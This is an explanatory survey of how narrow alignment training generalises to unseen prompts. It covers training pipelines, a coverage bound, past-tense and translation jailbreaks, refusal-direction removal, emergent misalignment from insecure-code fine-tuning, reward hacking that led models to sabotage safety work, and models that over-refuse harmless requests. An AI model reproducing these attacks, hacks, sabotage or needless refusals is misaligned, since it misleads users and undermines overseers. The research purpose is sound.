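# Whether alignment training on narrow data carries over to prompts the model never saw

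## How values are trained into a language model, and where the prompts come from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, and repeats. The text it writes is the response. Developers also want the model to help people, tell them the truth and decline to do harm. Alignment training is the part of training meant to produce this behavior, and it uses a limited set of prompts, while users can type anything they like.

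Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest using only medical questions. The model learns to say when it can't determine whether two drugs interact, and it stops inventing dosages. The developer then uses the model for coding, where honesty might mean reporting that two of forty tests still fail. None of the medical prompts involved software tests. Will the model report the failures, or will it claim that everything works?

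### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly released models, gives a figure of 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest. Nobody writes prompts at this stage, because each passage serves as the prompt for its own continuation. The resulting base model can continue careful medical advice or quackery, and frank bug reports or evasive ones, because its training text included all of them.

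Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter run with the same objective on more carefully chosen text. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for it, including agent trajectories, which are records of a model working through a task with tools. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used 100 billion tokens for *Olmo 3*, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. Base models and assistants are therefore less distinct than they were, because a current model's training text has usually contained plenty of assistant behaviour before the model is shown its first demonstration.

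Midtraining can also instill values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment midtraining as training on ordinary-looking documents whose facts, rules or motivations are meant to influence what the model does later. The developer writes a short specification and generates a large, varied set of documents from it. These documents have no user or assistant turns. For the medical model, they might be articles about an assistant that never overstates what it knows.

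Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) introduces prompts. The developer collects them, pairs each with a good response, and trains the model to imitate the responses. Both prompts and responses can come from users, paid contractors, public datasets or other models. The training loss is usually computed only on the response, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.

The next step uses preference data, which consists of prompts, two or more responses to each, and judgements of which response is better. For example, a labeller might prefer a response that says the evidence on a drug combination is thin over one that presents it as solid. The developer uses many such judgements to train a reward model, which can score any response to any prompt. Reinforcement learning (RL) then needs only prompts. The model being trained, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores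 them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the preference data itself.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) deliberately separated learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They pointed out that one can then ask separately whether the reward model and the policy are aligned. Either one can fail in the coding job. The reward model might give a high score to a confident false report about the tests. Or it might score such reports correctly, but the policy was never trained on a prompt where it could make one.

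For tasks with a checkable answer, developers now often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that marks the response right or wrong. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, describes a typical verifier for code. It extracts the last block of code from the response, runs it, and gives a reward of 1 if all the selected tests pass and 0 otherwise. The prose around the code doesn't affect the reward, so the same broken program gets 0 whether the model writes "this fails on empty input" or "all done".

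After that comes deployment, where users supply the prompts, or their software does.

### Who supplied the prompts

The best-known early pipeline used a different prompt set for each stage. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT with about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Most were prompts that customers had typed into a web page for trying out earlier versions of the model. Contractors wrote others, because users of plain GPT-3 seldom typed instructions and the team needed some to start from. The SFT and reward-model sets included both kinds, while the RL set included only customer prompts. Over 96% of the data was English. Of the customer prompts in the reward-model set, 45.6% were requests to generate text and 12.4% were open questions.

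Most developers disclose little about their data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made this complaint in *Tülu 3* and responded by publishing an open recipe. Recipes have changed a lot since then, partly in the order of their stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) still uses the standard sequence of pretraining, midtraining, SFT, DPO and RL. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, notes that DeepSeek-R1, which made RL for reasoning famous, went through SFT, RL, SFT and RL again, using the best outputs of the first RL run as demonstrations for the next SFT round. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran RL first, on five separate copies of the model, one for each domain, then merged their weights and finished with SFT.

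Prompts now also come from public datasets. Chang and colleagues took all 9 million of their SFT examples from 17 such datasets and commissioned no human labelling.

| Stage | Ouyang and colleagues: InstructGPT | Ettinger and colleagues: Olmo 3 Think 32B | Chang and colleagues: Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 prompts | 2.25 million, with many repeats | 9.01 million examples |
| Preferences | 33,000, for a reward model | 200,000, for DPO | none; an existing open reward model |
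| RL | 31,000 customer prompts | about 105,000: maths, code, precise instructions, chat | 121,161 reasoning and 29,405 coding prompts, several smaller sets, then 75,815 chat prompts |

RL prompts are also selected by difficulty. Chang and colleagues dropped reasoning prompts that the policy already solved more than 80% of the time, because a prompt provides no training signal when every attempt earns the same reward. The remaining prompts therefore reflect which problems are hard for the model rather than what users ask.

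Values get a small and uneven share of this training. In Rufus-Air, only the last of eight stages explicitly scores the final response for harmful content, and its prompts come from a public collection of chats whose responses average under 80 tokens. Chang and colleagues left out instruction-following and agentic prompts because the reward model could not score them reliably. The result is a real case of the medical example, with harmlessness in place of honesty. The finished model searches the web and edits code, but training rewarded it for harmlessness only in short chats.

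Olmo 3 offers weak evidence that safety need not decline when the RL data has no safety category. Its SFT and DPO sets each have one (about 86,000 and 12,000 prompts), but its RL set does not. The 32B model's score on safety tests still rose from 65.3 after DPO to 68.8 after RL, and to 83.6 when the team continued the RL run. The evidence is weak because some of the RL chat prompts came from the Tülu 3 SFT data, where the team also got safety prompts, so the RL set may include a few of them.

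### What the objectives average over

A reward model turns comparisons into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the form that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

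Equal scores give one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the gap between responses to the same prompt matters. Add ten to every score for one prompt and the formula gives the same probabilities, so scores do not compare across prompts. (The reward model in Rufus-Air gave an average of 12.08 to the responses people had rejected in one dataset and −4.23 to the responses people had chosen in another.) Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable, which means minimising

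$$L(r) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the preference dataset $D$.

RL then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises a second average. The core of the objective in Ouyang and colleagues is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{RL}},\; y\sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

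The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. It grows when the policy favours responses that the starting model would almost never have written, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The logarithm averaged over responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so the term is called the KL penalty. It is meant to keep the policy from finding odd responses that the reward model overrates. DPO replaces the reward with the same kind of log ratio and again averages over a preference dataset.

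Now write the RL average out prompt by prompt. If $d(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in the RL set, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x d(x)\,\big[\text{average reward on } x \;-\; \beta \cdot \text{KL divergence on } x\big].$$

A prompt outside the training set has $d(x) = 0$, so its bracketed term drops out of $J$. If the set contains only medical prompts, two policies that behave identically on all of them have the same $J$, even if one reports failing tests and the other lies about them. Rare prompts have little effect on $J$. If one prompt in a thousand concerns code, and lying on it lowers the reward by five points, the average reward falls by 0.005. The reward model's loss depends on its own prompt set in the same way.

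The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, but the algorithm measures the divergence only on RL prompts, so the penalty does not directly constrain the model on other prompts. InstructGPT's results are consistent with this. After RL, the model did worse on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ reduced reward substantially and never fully restored performance on those two tests. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RL updates, which adds an average over a much broader set of text to the objective, worked better. This preserves the model's ability to predict that text, but does not guarantee honesty. Many newer recipes omit the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed it, calling this common practice, and Chang and colleagues set it to zero for reasoning but kept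 a small one for training on web search.

Every prompt runs through the same weights, so an update that makes the model more candid about medical dosages also changes, by some amount, what it writes about code tests. The training objective does not determine the direction or size of that change. Both depend on the network, its weights before the update, and the features the prompts share.

### Overlap and shift

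Two prompt sets can overlap by containing the same prompts, which is common between training stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, reports that 117,025 of the roughly 370,000 DPO prompts for the earlier OLMo 2 models were reused unchanged from SFT.

Training and test sets can also contain the same kind of prompt without sharing any individual prompt, as when a patient asks about a pair of drugs that was not in the training data. Most reported test results concern this case. For instance, Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training, but those customers used the same web page for much the same purposes.

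The loosest overlap is in features such as topic, language and format. "Is this function safe to call from two threads?" differs in topic from the question about the drugs, but both are short questions in English whose honest answer may be "I am not sure". A forty-step session in a code repository has much less in common with either. Format alone can matter. When the K2 Team tested their merged model, one of the gaps they had to repair with extra SFT was its handling of unfamiliar formats for passing tool calls.

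Fine-tuning carried over unevenly in InstructGPT. The model followed instructions about code and in other languages, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few training prompts contained a false premise. Both observations come from hand-picked examples, and the team did not count how often either behavior occurred.

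Where overlap runs out, there is a shift, and it can occur in different places:

- **In the prompts.** The users ask about code and the training set was medical. More data does not necessarily make up for this. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic language tasks, and on customers' prompts both versions did worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Classification and question answering, the staple of such collections, made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. (The style of the answers differed too, so the prompts may not deserve all the blame.)
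- **In the responses.** The question is still medical, but RL has moved the policy to write answers unlike any that the labellers compared, perhaps much longer ones. The reward model has to score them all the same.
- **Between stages.** The reward model learned from one prompt set and RL uses another, so the mismatch exists before any user arrives. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that the final policy did markedly worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from the PPO prompts. A reward model built from a different base did even more damage.

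### What it means for a value to carry over

Suppose the medical model, when asked about code, writes "I am not certain, please check with a specialist". Something has carried over from its training, but perhaps only a habit of hedging. InstructGPT had this habit. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. A test that measures honesty by counting expressions of doubt would give that answer the top score.

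On a stricter reading, the training carries over only if the model still favours the accurate report over the pleasing one, whatever words this takes. On code, that often means an unhedged statement such as "two tests fail".

The strictest test is whether the model acts for the same reasons on new prompts. A model might answer medical questions honestly because honesty guides its choices, or because honest answers earned approval in training. Its answers to the medical prompts would look the same either way. The reason would show only on prompts where honesty and approval conflict, such as when a user plainly hopes to hear that faulty code works. Baines and colleagues tested a similar conflict with models that chose ships for trading runs. Some copies were midtrained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.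 All copies then trained on the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which the charter and profit always favoured the same ship. On new prompts where they favoured different ships, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit copy chose the more profitable ship 92% of the time. The demonstrations were consistent with either reason, and the earlier documents determined which one the models learned.

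Asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. When the researchers changed 2% of the demonstrations to favour profit over the charter, the charter copy's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The setting is artificial and the models are mid-sized, but the result is enough to show that professed honesty and honest conduct need to be measured separately.

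Researchers hold three views of what should happen when the medical model starts working on code. The first is that alignment holds only for prompts like those in training, so the developer can count on honesty about code only if prompts about code were common enough in training, as the formal guarantees require. The second is that narrow training changes a general trait, so training the model to be honest about drugs makes it more honest about everything, and training it to deceive would have the opposite effect. The third is that the pretrained model determines what the training teaches, so the same medical data could make one base model honest about code and teach another only to hedge.

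## The view that alignment reaches only as far as its training prompts

On this view, a developer who trains a model to be honest using only medical prompts has good reason to expect honesty about drugs but no reason to expect it about failing code tests, because the training objective included no prompts about code. If the model turns out to be honest only about medicine, the training worked as designed, and the developer's mistake was leaving out prompts about code.

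This view draws support from a theorem that gives conditions under which good behaviour has to carry over, and from past failures of safety training on prompts its developers had not thought to include.

### The coverage guarantee

The theorem comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model pipeline of the previous section). Their main subject is policies that exploit the mistakes of a reward model, and their remedy adds an imitation term to DPO. Corollary 5.8 extends their guarantee to new prompts. Let $d_0(x)$ be the share of prompt $x$ in training and $d_1(x)$ its share in deployment. The corollary assumes that

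$$C = \sup_x \frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}$$

is finite, which means that no prompt is more than $C$ times as frequent in deployment as in training. The policy's shortfall is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. With $N$ human comparisons in the preference data, the guarantee limits this shortfall to the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$ on training prompts and $C/\sqrt{N}$ on deployment prompts.

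The step from training to deployment takes one line, and it works for any kind of error. Let $e(x) \ge 0$ be the error on prompt $x$, for example the probability that the model lies. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_1}[e] = \sum_x \frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}\, d_0(x)\, e(x) \;\le\; C \sum_x d_0(x)\, e(x) = C\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[e].$$

So the error in deployment is at most $C$ times the error in training. This simple form assumes that errors can't be negative, that the model and the definition of an error stay the same, and that every deployment prompt had some chance of appearing in training. The training error also has to be measured on fresh prompts from the training distribution, since a model could memorise its examples and fail on new ones.

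The full corollary also assumes that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model can represent the true reward, that the preference data cover the responses the best policy would give, and that training finds the exact optimum. The notation omits a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. For rewards between 0 and 5, that factor is about 22,000. Nobody could certify a real model this way, but the bound still shows how the data needed grows with $C$. The guarantee improves only with the square root of $N$, so making up for a $C$ of 10 takes 100 times as many comparisons.

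### A worked example

Suppose tool-use prompts make up 0.1% of training and 20% of deployment, and the model fails on 1% of training prompts. Tool-use prompts are 200 times as frequent in deployment as in training, so $C$ is 200 and the bound on the deployment failure rate is 200 × 1%, or 200%. This bound is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

One can do better by asking where the failures could be. In the worst case the model fails on every tool-use prompt. That accounts for 0.1 of the 1 percentage point, and the other 0.9 points fall on the remaining 99.9% of prompts, a failure rate of about 0.9%. In deployment this gives

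$$0.20 \times 100\% + 0.80 \times 0.9\% \approx 20.7\%.$$

In the best case the model never fails with tools, and the deployment rate is about 0.8%. The same 1% in training is consistent with both. (Both figures assume that the mix of prompts within each group stays the same.)

| Tool-use share of training | Failures in training | $C$ | Bound | Worst case in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 200 | 200% | 20.7% |
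| 0.1% | 0.01% | 200 | 2% | 2% |
| 2% | 1% | 10 | 10% | 10% |

The developer can therefore get a useful guarantee by making failures a hundred times rarer overall, or by using twenty times as many tool-use prompts. The second is probably easier. These numbers are invented, but Rufus-Air's harmlessness training has the same kind of mismatch.

### Drawing the map

To apply the corollary to a real model, someone has to show that $C$ is small. Liu and colleagues tried to do this with a plot. They ran their training prompts and the prompts of two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, through an OpenAI embedding model. The model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then plotted every prompt along the two directions in which the training prompts varied most. From the overlap between benchmark and training prompts, they concluded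 that the coverage condition approximately held.

That overlap is weak evidence of coverage. The map's two axes leave out most of what the 1,536 numbers encode, and the team chose them for variation among the training prompts, so a feature found only in the test prompts may not show up. Merging distinct prompts into one point can also lower the largest ratio of test density to training density, but never raise it. Overlap on the map therefore can't establish coverage, although a region with test prompts and no training prompts would count against it.

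The benchmark scores are also largely inconclusive. On MT-Bench, one of the models trained with the new method scored 7.38 out of 10, and its DPO counterpart scored 7.28. Both started from a model that scored 5.09, so plain DPO produced nearly all of the gain without the new method's guarantee.

### Islands, lakes and bays

In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd (2026) argues that the usual division into in-distribution and out-of-distribution is too coarse. Herd compares the training data to an island, an image borrowed from earlier work on neural network models of the brain. For a network that learns to recognise forks, a new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is near the island's edge. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far out to sea. Herd puts most alignment tests near the edge.

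Some new inputs are partly covered by the training data. If a network trains on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a "lake", a gap with training examples on most sides but none with four tines. If it trains on forks with three to five tines, a six-tined fork is in a "bay", where the material, shape and lighting are familiar but the number of tines, a dimension that matters, is outside the training range. Similarly, an alignment prompt might have an ordinary topic, tone and length, and be new only because granting the request would let the model escape its developer's control.

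Herd proposes widening the training set in two ways. The first adds new kinds of decision, such as what to do when a user argues persuasively that the model should copy its own weights out of the developer's control, or when the model meets an argument that its real goal is not the one in its instructions. The second varies everything that shouldn't matter, including context, length and detail, so that the model doesn't tie its behaviour to them. A small proportion of such examples might be enough, which would keep the cost down. Herd adds that this could backfire if most of the training rewards seeking power and a last step teaches the model to call itself a harmless assistant, because a model that reasons well may conclude that the last step was wrong.

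Two commenters on the post raised objections. The first said that Anthropic had apparently done the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became better at recognising when it was being tested. Herd conceded that the attempt seemed to have backfired, and suggested more varied contexts. The second had spent a couple of years asking researchers how to tell what is in-distribution for a language model without getting a good answer, and Herd didn't have one either. A network may have separate features for honesty in general and for honesty when someone can check, and training for honesty could reinforce the narrower one.

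Some direct evidence suggests that the effects of alignment training weaken as prompts become less like the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, another on as many about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions used to create the documents, the "good" copy scored best and the "bad" copy worst. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, and on most chat tests the "good" and "bad" copies scored about the same. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

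The coverage view predicts roughly this result, although the tests differed in format and difficulty as well as distance. The view fits less well with the chat tests, where both trained copies did at least as well as the third, and substantially better on two tests. Some effect of the training did carry over, but it was mostly not the difference between good and bad conduct. The researchers suspect that either set of documents made alignment more salient to the model.

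### Refusals in other tenses and other languages

The clearest failure of coverage came from changing the tense of a request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that models which refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail would often explain how people used to make one. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 versions of each, and counted a request as answered if any version got a harmful reply. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the rewritten ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%. Allowing 20 attempts inflates the gap, but GPT-4o still gave a harmful reply 57% of the time with a single attempt.

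This is a bay in Herd's sense, because little about the requests was new except the tense. More training data also closed it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. They concluded that past-tense requests had been outside the distribution of the original refusal training.

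Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that refusal training often fails on requests rephrased in the past tense, but they also cited earlier findings that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. Translation changes far more of a request's words than a change of tense does, so judging similarity by wording would have led to the opposite prediction. They guessed that networks represent the same idea similarly across languages but need distinct representations for past and present.

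In 2023, alignment training carried over unevenly between languages, and worst to low-resource languages, those with little text online. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) cites a finding from that year that translation attacks succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time. Said and Sani's own audit in December 2025 shows how far this had changed. They wrote 60 harmful requests set in West Africa, on subjects such as local fraud schemes and home-made guns, and tested them on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus in English and Hausa, using four different time framings.

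The tense gap remained. The models responded safely to 40% of present-tense requests, 57% of those about the future and only 16% of those about the past. The language gap now varied by model. GPT-5.1 was safe 45% of the time in English and 31% in Hausa, Gemini did about equally badly in both, and Claude did better in Hausa (about 45%, against 37% in English). The absolute levels deserve little weight because the set of requests was small and the automatic judge was strict. Asking how students cheated in exams five years ago is also milder than asking how to cheat now, so some of the tense gap may be reasonable behaviour rather than a flaw in the training.

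According to the industry body Frontier Model Forum's brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), safety training rarely occurs outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) lists only a few experiments that have tried training on more languages.

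### What the network shares between prompts

Models whose safety training is this concentrated in English also refuse harmful requests in many other languages, so coverage is not the whole explanation. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, including Polish and Dutch, and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Khmer. The researchers sorted languages by their share of web text, a stand-in for pretraining data, so the lower rate in these low-resource languages may reflect how little of their text was in pretraining, and not only how few refusals were in the safety training.

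The researchers also took the difference between the networks' average internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts in the high-resource languages as a "harmfulness direction". This direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, including many where the model usually failed to refuse. But harmful prompts in those languages scored lower on it, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. The researchers used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to reset the threshold, then strengthened or removed the direction as the model wrote. This widened the gap between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 points to 54.5 without changing the weights.

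*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found something similar in 2025. A direction they extracted from English prompts was enough to switch off refusals in the other languages they tested, though few of those were low-resource. The density ratio depends only on how often prompts occur, so it would be the same even for a network that treated every language as a separate subject.

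A more basic problem with the bound is that nobody knows how to define $d_0$. If $d_0$ is the actual list of training prompts, almost every new prompt has a share of zero and $C$ is infinite. If $d_0$ is the wider process that produced the list, nobody can calculate it. In practice people sort prompts into kinds, as the worked example did with tool use, so $C$ depends on how they sort them. Sorting by topic would have made GPT-4o's refusal training look adequate in 2024, and few people would have thought to sort by tense. A later section covers better measures of distance, which have to solve this problem first.

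### What only this view predicts

This view leads to a different prediction from the other two. It could be tested by training several copies of one base model on the same number of honesty examples, while varying the share that involve tools. If alignment reaches only as far as its training prompts, dishonesty with tools should fall as that share rises, and extra medical examples should not reduce it. If narrow training changes a general trait, the copy trained with no tool examples should be about as honest with tools as the others. If the outcome depends mainly on the pretrained model, changing the base model should affect honesty with tools more than changing the share.

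The coverage view also predicts that teaching a model to refuse past-tense requests should not change its behaviour on other kinds of prompt. The past-tense experiment weakly suggests otherwise. The 5% mix that brought the attack's success rate down to 0% also raised the model's refusals of borderline but harmless requests from 3% to 22%, although every refusal in the training data answered a harmful request. A general increase in reluctance would also produce this pattern. Testing the repaired model on future-tense requests or requests in other languages would have been a better test, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no such results.

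## The view that narrow training changes a general trait

On this view, a model's behaviour on very different prompts comes largely from one disposition, which would explain why Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense training made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best-known evidence for the view comes from an experiment that made a model worse.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

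Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to cure boredom. Another model scored each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored low on alignment but still made sense.

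On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. On coding prompts like those in training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The training clearly carried over to unrelated prompts, though the effect was much weaker than on prompts like those in training. This result is consistent with the coverage view but not predicted by it.

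The most informative control changed only the user's request, which now asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code without becoming misaligned elsewhere, so the spread of misalignment depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it. A hidden trigger in the prompt could also confine the misalignment to some contexts. Other researchers have since found emergent misalignment in several model families and after training on bad medical, financial and risk-taking advice.

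### How a persona could carry the change

On one account, a base model has learned to write like many kinds of author, and assistant training makes it favour one helpful character, or persona. Fine-tuning on insecure code gives the model evidence for a different persona.

A simple way to formalise this treats the model as a mixture of characters $c$. After training on examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the weight on each character is

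$$P(c \mid D) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c).$$

Suppose a malicious character starts out 10,000 times less likely than the helpful one, but is ten times as likely to put a flaw in someone's code. After four examples of flawed code, the two are equally likely, and after six the malicious one is 100 times as likely. The malicious character then also answers questions unrelated to code, such as ones about boredom. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, the helpful character would write it too, so the examples wouldn't change the odds.

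Under this formula, narrow training might not change the general trait, because a character who sabotages code but is kind about everything else fits the training data just as well as one who is malicious throughout. The malicious character ends up with more weight only if it started with more. Gradient descent also doesn't compute this formula, and a model that misbehaves on a fifth of questions has hardly switched from one character to another.

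Interpretability work supports this view more directly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to toxic personas. Shifting the activations along these directions increased misaligned behaviour across many tasks. Dupré la Tour later found that training on bad advice suppresses features tied to explaining and giving advice, and that reactivating those features realigned the model.

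The evidence from RL is more mixed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave models documents about reward hacks, which are ways to earn reward without doing the task, and then trained them in coding environments that allowed such cheating. At about the time the models learned to cheat, they began trying to sabotage safety work. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training to misbehave, reduced the spread of misbehaviour, much as the security class did. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat through RL alone without such severe misbehaviour elsewhere. The documents in the first study may have helped link cheating with a bad character.

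### Changing the topic or changing the task

"Unrelated prompts" can differ from the training prompts in topic or in task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They paired each of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with each of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They then fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on bad responses from each of the twelve combinations and tested every copy on all twelve.

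Misalignment spread more readily between topics than between tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject tended to tutor badly in the others, but models trained to give bad critiques were much less misaligned as tutors. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. Some prompts also leave little room for harm. A model asked to summarise a passage of mathematics can hardly be malicious without becoming incoherent, so a low rate of misalignment on such prompts doesn't prove that the disposition is absent.

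The researchers repeated the test in an artificial language, using a small network trained from scratch. Each task had two acceptable answers, which they arbitrarily labelled "aligned" and "misaligned". They first trained the network to give the aligned answer everywhere, then to give the misaligned answer in one combination of topic and task. The misaligned answers again spread to other topics, but much less to other tasks. The network had never been trained on text about villains, so it can't have adopted a villain's persona. A simpler explanation is that the first round of training built a shared preference for one kind of answer, and the second partly reversed it. In a model trained on text about people, this shared preference may take the form of a persona.

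Good behaviour spread more evenly than bad behaviour. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned language models on good responses, misalignment fell close to zero in most of the twelve combinations, whichever task had caused it. This gives the trait view some support, but the models had been aligned before the experiment began, and restoring an old disposition may be easier than creating a new one.

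### Training for good traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether narrow training can improve a general trait. They trained a model using RL, both with and without a small amount of data that rewards good conduct. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, accepting correction or shutdown, planning for what might go wrong, and applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. A few, such as giving a lot of practical value in a short answer, concern usefulness more than ethics.

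A language model wrote each training conversation from descriptions of a trait and of one of twelve domains, including health, law, engineering, education and creative writing. The team steered the model towards cases where neither refusing nor simply obeying would be adequate. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes, but changing the brightness requires a firmware update and most of the robots are working. Under the grading criteria, the best response is a workaround without new firmware or, failing that, an update to a few charging robots, with clear conditions for aborting it and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

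The beneficial-trait model got 5% of its RL data from this set and 95% from OpenAI's standard mix. A baseline started from the same model and trained with the same amount of computing power on the standard mix alone. On new conversations testing seven of the fifteen traits, the baseline averaged 0.406 and the beneficial-trait model averaged 0.607. This result shows only that the training worked on the kind of prompt it used.

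The evidence for a general trait comes from 53 other evaluations, which the team did not build for this dataset. Their topics include deception, scheming, cheating on code, safety and health. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

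These runs still shared topics with some of the evaluations, so the team trained two more models. One got its 5% from health conversations alone and was tested on 19 evaluations outside health, much like the medical model that moves to coding. The health-trained model beat the baseline on 17 of the 19 and scored an average of 11.3 points higher overall. Fourteen gains and one loss were significant. On coding tasks built to expose cheating, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663, and its score on a set of questions about its values rose from 0.940 to 0.983. A small gain on a broader misalignment test could easily have been chance.

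The other model was trained on data that excluded health and science, and the team tested it on health. It also improved, but the evidence for this run is more limited. Jagadeesh and colleagues plot four evaluations, two of medical answers and two of mental-health conversations, and describe the gains as similar to the full model's. The full model, whose training data included health, beat the baseline on nine of ten health evaluations, seven of them significantly.

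| Source of the replaced 5% | Tested on | Better than baseline | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | 53 outside evaluations | 44 | 30 | 3 |
| All twelve domains | 10 health evaluations | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Health only | 19 non-health evaluations | 17 | 14 | 1 |
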